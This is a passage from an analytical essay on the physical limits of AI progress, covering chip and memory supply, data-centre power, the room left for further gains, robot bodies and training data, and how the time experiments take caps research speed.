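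Performance per watt shows the same pattern. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, performs 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit FLOP/s on about 1,000 watts, which is 1.6 times as many operations per joule as the H100. With 4-bit numbers it performs four times as many operations as with 16-bit numbers. The trend in performance per dollar is less clear, since a chip that is twice as fast saves no money if it costs twice as much. Patel and Nishball warn that comparisons between the two generations are less simple than Nvidia suggests. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that the old trend of twice as many transistors for the same price every two years has already stalled by some measures.

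AI models, meanwhile, have shown no sign of a plateau. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. When Dettmers wrote his essay, he thought Google's latest Gemini model might signal a plateau. So far that looks wrong, but his forecast of one or two more years can't be proved wrong until the end of 2027.

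A steady rise in the index is also compatible with his rule, because the resources behind it have grown exponentially. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about 725 billion dollars on equipment and buildings that year, 77% more than in 2025. The index cannot show how much of the progress that money bought, but older trends allow a rough division:

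| Source of growth | Factor per year | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better chips | 1.4 | Energy efficiency of leading AI chips |
| More chips, more power and longer runs | 3 | 4.2-fold growth in training computation, divided by 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 2.8 | Computation for a given result halves every eight months |

The last row comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, which studied models from 2012 to 2023. The rows cover different periods, and energy efficiency is only one measure of a better chip, but the three factors multiply to about 12 a year. If chips stopped improving, the product would fall to 8.5. Dettmers could therefore be right about GPUs but wrong about the end of progress, as long as companies can keep tripling the amount of hardware they use each year and researchers keep finding better algorithms. Tripling every year for four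 years would require manufacturing and powering 81 times as much hardware.

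## Supplying chips, memory and electricity

If companies could only double their hardware each year instead of tripling it, the same 81-fold growth would take a little over six years, and at 40% a year it would take thirteen. A shortage of memory chips or grid connections affects how fast hardware grows, but it doesn't change how much people could eventually build, which depends on the energy and materials within reach.

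### From the chip factory to the power plant

An AI chip depends on several industries before it can do any work, and the slowest of them limits the pace of the whole supply chain. A few factories, most of them owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC, make the processors. Other factories make DRAM and stack it in layers, and packaging plants then mount the processor and memory on a common base. The data centre needs a building, cooling, transformers, a grid connection and a power plant.

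Memory is one of the slowest supplies to expand at present. Stacking memory chips is hard because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of twelve layers has a 99% chance of being intact, 89% of the stacks work, but at 97% per layer only 69% do. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest producers, expect shortages for years even though they are investing more. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, gives increasingly complex manufacturing as one reason.

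In April 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). Samsung expects it to last at least until 2028 and SK Hynix until 2030, according to 24tv.ua's *SK Hynix сказали, коли закінчиться дефіцит оперативної пам’яті*. SK Hynix has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to long-term customers.

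Memory makers profit from the belief that memory will stay scarce, as TechRadar points out in *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026). Wang (2026) reports in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that some investors worry about a glut instead. The industry has swung between shortage and glut before, so a glut is quite possible, especially if spending on AI falls.

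Money alone can't end the memory shortage quickly. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that SK Hynix took in a record 78.3 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026. That is six times the cost of the 13-billion-dollar plant it announced earlier that year, but the plant will not start operating until 2030.

Supplying electricity also involves delays. The table combines that plant's date with the construction times from Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

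| What has to be built | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Memory factory | about 4 years, for SK Hynix's new plant |
| Very large data centre | about 1 to 5 years, unless a moratorium stops it |
| Renewable power plant | 1 to 5 years |
| Transmission works | 3 to 5 times longer than the power plant |

A company can therefore finish a data centre and a solar farm years before the grid operator connects them. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including solar farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting in grid queues worldwide, according to Energize's *Rising electricity demand exposes global grid investment shortfall*. (A gigawatt is a billion watts.) In Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas, planned data centres alone would need far more than the peak demand the grids can support, as Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports. The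 IEA doesn't expect companies to build all of them. It suggests that grid operators could connect data centres sooner if the owners agreed to draw less power when demand is high.

AI data centres are also hard to supply with electricity because their power draw repeatedly swings by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. They need batteries to smooth out these swings, and the IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030.

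Some American developers plan to build gas-fired plants for data centres rather than wait for the grid. By August 2026, they had plans for about 180 gigawatts, nearly as much as all the gas capacity in the European Union, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. But gas turbines are also scarce, since orders rose by 70% in 2025. A site that relies on its own gas plant also needs 30% to 70% extra capacity to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in load. In April, the IEA expected only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030.

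Developers accept this expense because the chips cost far more than the power. A leading AI data centre costs 40,000 to 50,000 dollars per kilowatt, including the chips, or about 9,000 dollars a year over five years. A kilowatt running all year uses 1,300 to 1,750 dollars of electricity at 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total cost by only about 15%, whereas a year's delay would leave the chips idle for a fifth of their life.

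### What companies have built by late 2026

The largest AI data centre is the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). It has about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computing hardware, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and the number of chips. It expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

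Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, including gains from better chips, while the computation used for training has grown 4.2-fold a year. Companies still have some slack, since a three-month training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 64,000 H100s at 20% utilization and the largest site had the equivalent of 300,000 by June 2025. But they also need chips for experiments and for running models.

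The sites now under construction suggest slower growth. The largest, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That is 2.2 times New Carlisle's present power, so power at the largest site would grow about 1.7-fold a year. With chips becoming 40% more efficient each year, its computing capacity would grow about 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started, so a larger site that is not yet listed could still overtake Microsoft's.

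For the world as a whole, the main figures are:

| Quantity | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Electricity used by all data centres, 2025 | 485 terawatt-hours |
| The IEA's projection for 2030, April 2026 | 950 terawatt-hours |
| The IEA's projection for 2030, November 2026 | 1,000 terawatt-hours |
| Capacity of all data centres, late 2026 | 120 gigawatts |
| Further capacity expected by the end of the decade | 120 gigawatts |
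| Investment in data centres, 2025 | 565 billion dollars |
| Further investment expected by 2030, including energy equipment | 4 trillion dollars |

The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* reports that the world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Data centres accounted for 1.7% of that, and the IEA expects their share to reach about 3% by 2030. It also tracks 93 sites built specifically for AI. Their combined capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years and should reach about 50 when they are complete.

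The IEA expects AI data centres to use about 350 terawatt-hours more electricity a year by 2030, or 40 gigawatts on average. That would run 3.3 million human-level machines around the clock if each used 12 kilowatts, the figure that follows from Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power. More efficient computing could raise that number considerably. According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold every year. Total consumption has still risen because more people use AI, and they use it for harder tasks.

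The IEA's projections already allow for shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment. The projected expansion also depends on outside investors, because the largest technology companies can no longer pay for all the construction from their own funds. If lenders lost confidence, the expansion could slow even if every factory and power line remained available.

### Data centres in space

Several companies, including Google and SpaceX, have proposed putting data centres in orbit, where a satellite can stay in sunlight nearly all the time and needs no grid connection. Orbit has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to shed its heat as infrared radiation. A surface at absolute temperature T radiates εσT⁴ watts per square metre, where ε measures how well the surface emits (at most 1) and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. With ε at 0.9, a flat panel at 60 °C radiates about 1,250 watts per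 square metre of panel, counting both sides.

An H100 would need a little over half a square metre of this radiator. A one-gigawatt data centre would need 0.8 square kilometres, plus about 3 square kilometres of solar panels at 25% efficiency. The radiators would have to be somewhat larger than this because they also absorb heat from the Sun and the Earth. Cooling in space is therefore possible, and the radiators take up less area than the solar panels.

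Launching the equipment is harder. At an assumed 5 kilograms per square metre, the panels and radiators would weigh nearly 19,000 tonnes, about 45 times as much as the International Space Station. Data centres in orbit would also not ease the shortage of chips and memory, because they need the same ones as data centres on the ground.

### How much room is left

In a March 2025 note, Forethought tried to estimate how far AI could progress before reaching effective physical limits. It measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were more hardware. If a new training method gets the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles.

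The last two columns of the table compare Forethought's estimates with recent growth, using the rates given earlier for algorithms, chips, and the amount of hardware and time used in training.

| Source of progress | Room left (orders of magnitude) | Recent growth per year | Years to use it up at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 12 | 2.8-fold | 27 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 1.4-fold | 41 |
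| Chip production, on Earth | 5 | 3-fold | 10 |
| Chip production, with all the Sun's output | 14 | 3-fold | 29 |

These rates are unlikely to hold for decades, but they show that production on Earth would reach its limits first. Forethought adds up the rows to get 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, or 32 with all the Sun's energy.

The figure for chips comes from the distance to the Landauer limit. The figure for production starts from AI's share of the world's electricity, which Forethought put at 0.1% to 0.3%. If that share could grow 100-fold and solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply 3,000-fold, the energy available to AI could grow 300,000-fold, or between five and six orders of magnitude. Solar collectors throughout the solar system could capture about a billion times more, which adds another nine orders of magnitude.

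Part of the 100-fold growth has already happened. The IEA expects AI data centres to triple their consumption by 2030. If that means 350 extra terawatt-hours, they used about 175 in 2025, or 0.6% of the world's electricity. Reaching a share of 10% to 30% would now take only 16- to 50-fold growth. The factor of 3,000 is also on the high side. The world's electricity use averages 3.3 × 10¹² watts, and 3,000 times that is about 10¹⁶ watts. Covering all the land on Earth with panels that deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre, which is realistic for a sunny site, would yield 6 × 10¹⁵ watts. Together, these corrections lower the estimate by only about a factor of 10.

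The software figure is much weaker. Forethought reaches it as follows:

1. A person does about 10²⁴ FLOP of learning in a lifetime.
2. Training GPT-6, which did not exist at the time, would take 10²⁹ FLOP if models kept growing as they had from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
3. If GPT-6 then thought about as well as a person for each operation it performed, the person would have learned with 100,000 times less computation. Software could therefore improve by at least five orders of magnitude.
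4. The brain is not the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives in concentrated study, and evolution searched blindly for the brain's methods of learning. Better data and better algorithms could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.
5. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

The second step looks doubtful now. Recent frontier training runs take about 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousandth of what Forethought assumed for GPT-6. Using 10²⁶ instead lowers the range to between 6 and 12, with a midpoint of 9. The first step assumes that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith's preferred range extends a factor of 100 in either direction. Given both uncertainties, the total could be anywhere from 4 to 17. The first step also leaves out evolution's contribution.

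No measurement supports the range in the fourth step. Differences in ability between people suggest that a learner can be better than the average brain, but they don't show how much better. No law of physics sets a limit for software as Landauer's principle does for erasing bits, so the 12 is a guess about how good a learning method can be.

Forethought calls its work a "rough research note" and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. It deliberately leaves out human constraints such as regulation, and it accepts that progress could slow long before reaching the physical limits. Still, the note makes a nearby physical ceiling look unlikely, since even with only 4 orders of magnitude for software and 4 for production on Earth, the total would be 14.

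### Whether machines could expand their own supply

Machines that could do the work of builders, miners and factory workers could make more machines, which could make more in turn. How fast they could multiply depends partly on the energy payback time, which is how long an energy source takes to produce the energy used to make it. If a solar panel takes 730 kilowatt-hours to make and produces 2 a day, its payback time is one year. A fleet of such panels that devoted all its output to making new panels would take at least 0.69 years (about eight months) to double, even if labour, land and machinery were free.

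Epoch AI could think of only one public calculation of this kind that starts from explicit assumptions about AI, Damon Binder's work on energy production. Binder began with data on what each American industry buys from the others, and assumed that robots and computers replaced all human labour. The economy could then double in about seven months on fossil fuels. On today's solar panels it could double in about 17 months, because electricity would take longer than any other industry to recoup its inputs.

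Binder then designed a solar power system that could be copied quickly. Most of the material in an ordinary panel is there to make it last 25 years outdoors. His panel only has to last one year, so it can be a thin plastic film that robots unroll and staple to the ground. In about ten days, the system would generate the energy needed to make it, including its batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines. If its materials were made with the thermodynamic minimum of energy, this would take about three days, so further inventions could not speed it up enormously. The whole system, including the factories that make the parts, could double in about 16 days once the time for each step is counted.

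This depends on parts that nobody has proved at scale. The panels use a type of solar cell that is not yet in mass production, and the batteries need a catalyst that researchers have tested for hundreds of hours rather than a year. A system delivering 10¹⁴ watts, about 30 times the world's present electricity use, would also need more iodine and caesium than all known reserves contain. Doubling every 16 days, it would reach that output in under three months. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and other cells could do without caesium, but both alternatives would take time to set up.

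Energy may not be the slowest part to expand. Robots and chips need far more complicated factories than plastic film does. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had put all of that value into more buildings and equipment, their capital would have taken about two years to double.

Growth would speed up if machines became cheaper as people built more of them. In many industries, costs halve with every one to five doublings of production. If the first doubling took two years and costs halved every three doublings, a thousandfold expansion would take about nine years, compared with 20 if costs stayed the same. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, mostly because people still have to build them and nobody is trying to make as many as possible.

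Sceptics reply that permits, materials and construction would slow everything down, and evidence from 2026 supports them for the near future. Companies with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend still wait years for memory plants and power lines. Communities oppose new data centres, and some places have stopped them. AI could speed up design work and paperwork, but it can't shorten a public hearing or a legal waiting period unless a government changes the rules.

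A government that feared falling behind a rival might well loosen its permit rules, so permits are a weaker obstacle over a decade or two than they look. Construction is harder to speed up, because the number of skilled workers limits how much anyone can build until robots can do the physical work. Better algorithms, by contrast, need no new factories, and a company can install them on every chip it already owns, though the experiments needed to find them use the same scarce chips.

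## Bodies, touch and the pace of the physical world

Sceptics give three reasons for thinking that robots are far from being able to replace skilled workers:

- Hardware: nobody can yet build a body as good as an animal's.
- Data: nobody has the recordings a machine would need to learn how to use such a body.
- Embodiment: a machine without a body cannot be intelligent at all.

A lack of hardware or data would hold back only machines that do physical work. But if the claim about embodiment is true, software in a data centre can never be AGI, even under the narrower definition that covers only cognitive tasks.

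### Robot bodies and animal bodies

The table compares a person who has 15 kilograms of fat with a humanoid robot that has a 2-kilowatt-hour battery. The figures are typical values.

| | Person | Robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy stored per kilogram | 38 million joules (fat) | 0.9 million joules (lithium-ion battery) |
| Share of that energy that becomes movement | about 25% | about 75% |
| Total energy carried | 158 kilowatt-hours | 2 kilowatt-hours |
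| Peak power per kilogram of muscle or motor | 200 to 300 watts | over 1,000 watts |
| Pressure sensors in one hand | about 17,000 | none in many grippers |

A kilogram of fat stores about 42 times as much energy as a kilogram of battery, but provides only about 14 times as much useful work because muscles waste more energy than motors. At 100 watts, the person could live on stored fat for about two months. If the robot draws 500 watts, its battery lasts four hours. At a humanoid Olympiad in Greece, robots occasionally stopped for a battery change, according to Gulf Today's *Humanoid robots showcase skills at Ancient Olympia* (2025). Short battery life matters less in a factory, since some humanoids can swap their own batteries. A robot can also burn fuel, as Boston Dynamics' four-legged BigDog did, though its engine was very loud.

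Motors produce more power than muscle for their weight, but they do it by spinning fast with little force. Limbs need a lot of force at low speed, so most robots have gears between the motor and the joint. A 50-to-1 gearbox multiplies the turning force by 50. It also multiplies the inertia of the spinning part by 2,500 (50 squared) for anything that pushes on the limb, which makes the limb stiff and its impacts hard.

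Rodney Brooks, a longtime MIT roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner, explains why walking robots are dangerous in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. People store energy in their tendons at each step and reuse it in the next, and simple mechanical walkers can go down a gentle slope with no motor. Most humanoid robots instead have stiff legs and strong motors that add energy whenever the robot starts to tip over. If it falls anyway, that energy goes into fast-moving metal limbs. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-sized walking robot.

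Small humanoids seem safe, but the danger grows quickly with size. Brooks points out that a robot twice as tall has eight times the mass and falls twice as far, so its fall releases 16 times as much energy. Wheels avoid most of this problem. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, explains that he prefers a wheeled base with arms and a head.

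Touch is harder to replace. A person can easily find a single grain of sand by touch. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. This normally takes her seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, it takes about four times as long, and she fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table. Some laboratory sensors film a soft artificial skin from the inside and measure pressure at more points than a human fingertip does. Holson still considers touch sensors far worse, more expensive and more delicate than cameras. In Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, Ludovic Righetti of New York University says that robot hands can be very dexterous but cannot match the sensitivity of human ones.

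Machines also wear out, without the body's ability to repair itself. The robot maker Reflex wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. At one bend every two seconds for eight hours a day, a wire would reach that number in a little under four years. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work, so most factory robots still use two-jaw grippers or suction cups.

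Animals show that none of these shortcomings is a physical limit. Remote control helps show how much today's hardware limits robots, because a human operator supplies the skill and any remaining failures come mostly from the robot's body and the controls. In September 2025 Holson proposed fifteen everyday tasks for humanoids, such as using a key, turning a sock inside out and making a peanut butter sandwich. IEEE Spectrum's *humanoid robot olympics* explains why they are difficult. A spray bottle, for example, needs one strong finger that moves independently of the others. The company Physical Intelligence had people steer its robots through many of these tasks to record training examples. Only two of the hardest tasks were physically impossible. The robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could not peel an orange without a metal tool. For most of the others,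 the hardware was good enough and the robot only needed to learn the skill.

### The data that robots lack

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of Ambi Robotics, estimated how much training data robots lack. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and look at everything used to train a large model of text and images, he writes in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). Robots need video combined with a record of every motor command, and the largest such collection he knew of held about one year of data. At that rate, he calculated, a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away. He does expect such robots eventually, and his figure is a warning about present methods rather than a forecast.

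Operators can produce the data by steering robots, but this is slow. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) adds that the recordings usually cover few places and few tasks. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but exact finger movements in three dimensions are very hard to work out from flat images.

Simulation works well for walking. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the company trained its balance and movement software in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, then used it directly on real robots. If each simulation ran at normal speed, an hour would provide 23 years of practice. Goldberg explains that the same method often fails for handling objects because the result depends on exactly where surfaces touch, how they deform, and how much friction their microscopic roughness produces, all of which are extremely hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a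 robot drop a glass of water.

Goldberg's own solution is to gather data from robots that already do paid work. Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages. They combine conventional engineering with learning, which makes them reliable enough to sell before there is enough data to learn everything.

Brooks has a more basic objection, that companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, but engineers first prepared each kind of data in a way that suited it. Speech programs cut the sound into short overlapping slices and separate the frequencies. Image programs keep track of which pixels are neighbours. Language models divide text into about 50,000 kinds of token. Much of this preparation came from telephones, cameras and writing, which people had developed to communicate across distance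 and time. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording touch and playing it back.

In 2025 Figure and Tesla planned to train their humanoids mainly on videos of people doing chores. Brooks argued that video leaves out most of the information a hand uses. He also suspected that robots were learning the wrong thing, because their programs usually go straight from the current sensor readings to the next movement, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace people in manual jobs within decades.

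The amount of data has grown quickly since then. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* used over 100,000 hours, or 11 years, of recordings that people made with handheld grippers. Bai (2026) reports in *Il robot che ha piegato 200 scatole di fila senza sbagliare una* that Generalist AI collected more than 500,000 hours, or 57 years, from devices that people wore during everyday activities. Goldberg might not count these recordings, because they contain no robot motor commands, but models trained on them do control robots.

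His timetable also assumed a constant rate of data collection. Ten thousand robots working day and night would record 100,000 years of data in ten years. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 62,500 humanoids in 2026. But a fleet that repeats one movement all day adds little new data. Asimov, a San Francisco company, sends cleaners covered in sensors into people's homes. According to Hindustan Times, the first visit is free but later ones cost money, apparently because repeated recordings are worth less.

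Brooks's argument about touch has held up only partly. Holson had expected using a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone. A camera close to the fingers shows rubber and bread deforming, and the model can estimate the force from that. Cameras do not help where their view is blocked, as in Brooks's example of reaching into a bag, recognising several objects by feel and pulling out the right one. When a commenter pointed to a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk, Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what nursing or factory work requires. Figure has since put touch sensors in its robots' fingertips.

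### What robots can do in 2026

The Chinese company AgiBot ran the most informative test of whether more data helps. For *GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026), it trained four versions of one model on different amounts of data. Each version attempted 100 tasks ten times on each of two kinds of robot. The rooms, lighting and objects were not in the training data, and the models had no extra practice on the tasks.

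| Hours of data in the final training stage | Success on the main robot | Success on a robot with under 2% of the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% | 31.1% |

The second robot also improved, although it supplied very little of the data, so skills learned with one body partly carry over to another. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) also found that success kept rising as training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

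Success in AgiBot's test depended heavily on how often a skill appeared in the training data. Wiping and sweeping use similar movements, but the model succeeded in 77% of wiping trials after 824 hours of examples and in only 3% of sweeping trials after 65 hours. It failed all 240 trials with a zip.

A crude extrapolation suggests that this method is far from reliable. With 100 times as much data, the odds of success on the main robot rose by a factor of 3.8. If the odds kept rising at that rate, reaching a 90% success rate would take about 130 million hours, or 15,000 years, of data. At the faster rate between the last two rows, it would take about 1,200 years. The true totals are higher, because all four versions shared parts that AgiBot had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of data. Both estimates are still well below Goldberg's 100,000 years, and a better training method could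 reduce them much further.

Training on a particular task requires far less data. For *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of examples for most of Holson's tasks and succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. According to Scientific American, the company completed 11 of the 15 tasks within months of Holson's challenge. Generalist AI says that its GEN-1 model needs about one hour of robot data per task and succeeds 99% of the time on a set of simple tasks, compared with 64% for its previous model and 19% for a model with no earlier training. GEN-1 also folded boxes more than 200 times in a row without help.

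Generalist's next model, GEN-1.5, can attempt a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without retraining. Wallstreetcn's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* describes a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, and that used a banana instead when researchers swapped one in for the brush.

Unfamiliar homes are harder for robots. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never seen. The robots had practised the same chores elsewhere. They finished the whole chore in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for robots using a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour.

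Humanoids in factories are more reliable, but each does very little:

- A Figure robot at BMW loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds. It performed that single operation throughout, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*.
- In a bearing factory, Kuavo robots load parts with over 98% success. They take 35 to 40 seconds for each one, where a skilled worker takes about 15.
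- UBTech says its Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive as a person. A worker still has to change its hands between tasks, as Jacobs writes in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*.
- Xiaomi's robot raised its success rate at supplying nuts to a car production line from 90.2% to 98% in four months. People reach about 99%.

The last of these figures looks better than it is. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) calculates that in an eight-hour shift of about 379 cycles, the robot would fail nearly eight times and a person fewer than four. Xiaomi did not say how it counted attempts or how often someone had to help.

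Robots can now repeat a few practised movements reliably in a prepared place, and they complete about half of some simple household chores in an unfamiliar place. Brooks was too pessimistic about what robots could learn from cameras, but nobody has shown anything like the general dexterity he was writing about. Holson, who used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, now says at least six years. He warns that a robot may fail if someone changes the table, the lighting or the sock, and that each step towards handling such changes takes about ten times as much data.

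### Whether intelligence needs a body

When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, a person had to move its pieces. Hans Moravec had noted in 1988 that computers could easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this difference to evolution. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to become good at seeing and moving, so these skills seem easy to us. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels difficult, although it may require much less computation.

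Physical Intelligence adds an explanation based on the scarcity of written data. People write a lot about mathematics but hardly anything about how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan, because everyone knows how to do it but can't put it into words.

If reasoning is easier for machines than movement, as Moravec observed, they can learn to reason without first learning to move. People often use his observation to argue for embodiment, but it fits the opposite view at least as well.

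Brooks provided a better argument in the 1980s with robots that had no central model of the world. One of them, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices at MIT. It worked roughly as follows:

1. One part of the program looked for tables and drove towards them.
2. Near a table, another part was more likely to detect a can, and turned the robot to face it.
3. The arm reached out whenever the wheels were still.
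4. The hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam of light between its fingers.

Each of these parts reacted only to what its own sensors detected, without receiving messages or maps from the others. The situation one part created triggered the next. Brooks concluded that a robot can use the world itself as its model, and that intelligence grows out of this kind of direct interaction.

The body can also replace some of the computing. The unpowered walkers that Brooks describes need no program, because the length and weight of their legs produce the right movement. A soft fingertip moulds itself to an object, so the controller does not need to know the exact shape. These examples show that a good body makes some problems easier, though a mind without a body may still be possible.

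Brooks quotes Alan Turing's 1948 view that the sure way to build a thinking machine was to replace every part of a person with machinery and let the result "roam the countryside". Turing thought this impractical and suggested starting with areas that need little contact with the world, such as chess, mathematics and code-breaking. He considered language learning the most impressive possibility, but feared that it depended too much on senses and movement.

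Language turned out to be where machines without bodies did best. Models trained mostly on text, images and code now hold conversations, write working programs and solve problems at the gold-medal level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Brooks admits that the success of language models made his head spin, because most researchers had expected language to require experience of the world. If a body were necessary for intelligence in general, these systems should have failed at far more than they do. (Whether they understand the words they use is a separate question, taken up later.)

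A weaker version of the argument still holds. The people who wrote the training text had bodies, so the models learned from physical experience at second hand. The evidence is mixed on how much this knowledge helps with physical tasks. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was not designed to control robots, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm when it receives video from the robot's point of view. But when Physical Intelligence trained an ordinary model of text and images on its examples of Holson's tasks, the model never completed any of them. The version already trained on many other robot tasks succeeded about half the time.

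A machine needs data from physical activity to learn fine physical skills. It can learn from recordings made by other robots or by people, so it does not need to have developed in a body of its own.

### How far experiments limit speed

A machine without a body could still do science by reasoning and asking people or robots to carry out its experiments, but it would have to wait for the results, however fast it thought. Human cells in a dish take about a day to divide. Engineers usually test concrete after 28 days, because it hardens slowly. A medical trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years.

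Suppose a ten-year project consists of five years of thinking and five years of experiments, one after the other. If a machine thinks 1,000 times as fast as people do, it finishes the thinking in less than two days. The experiments still take five years, so the project goes only about twice as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking would save less than two more days.

If experiments take up a share w of a project's original time and thinking takes up the rest, making the thinking k times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of 1/(w + (1 − w)/k). The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same point in 1967 about programs in which only some of the work can run in parallel.

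| Share of time spent on experiments | Gain if thinking is 1,000 times as fast | Maximum gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 |

The formula assumes that faster thinking does not shorten the experiments, which is probably too pessimistic. Much of the time counted as experiments is spent waiting for staff, equipment or deliveries. If only one of the five years is spent on processes that nobody can speed up, the maximum gain rises from 2 to 10.

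Better planning can also reduce the number of experiments. Suppose a factory has 1,000 batches of a chemical, one of which is contaminated, and the test for contamination takes a week. Testing the batches one at a time would take about 500 weeks on average. If a chemist instead mixes samples from half the batches and tests the mixture, the result shows which half contains the contaminated batch. Repeated halving finds it in ten weeks.

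A still better plan takes one week. The chemist numbers the batches from 1 to 1,000 in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepares ten mixtures. The first contains a sample from every batch whose first digit is 1, the second from every batch whose second digit is 1, and so on. The chemist tests all ten at once, then reads each positive result as a 1 and each negative result as a 0 to get the number of the contaminated batch. More thinking cannot reduce the time further, because a single test takes a week.

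Parallel work helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. A plant breeder can grow a million seedlings at once, but cannot cross the best of them before they flower.

Engineers can sometimes speed up the process itself. As a rule of thumb, chemical ageing doubles in speed with every 10 °C rise, so a material ages eight times as fast at 50 °C as at 20 °C, and a 15-month test can imitate ten years of use. But the heat may cause failures that would never happen in normal use, and the test may miss failures with other causes, such as repeated bending.

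Simulation can eliminate the wait where scientists know the rules and can measure the starting conditions. Chip designers simulate a circuit extensively before anyone manufactures it. Robot hands are harder to simulate because, although the equations for friction may be good enough, nobody knows the microscopic shape of every surface. In biology, scientists also lack many of the rules, because nobody has a complete account of the reactions inside a human cell.

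Some companies now train programs called world models, which learn from recordings to predict what will happen next without anyone writing down the rules. Wayve and Waymo use them to prepare self-driving cars for unusual situations. According to Hindustan Times, world models struggle with situations outside their training data, so somebody eventually has to collect data on those situations in the real world. A simulated drug trial would have the same problem, because it can reveal a side effect only if the model already includes the biology behind it.

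## What repeating evolution would cost and how far it could go

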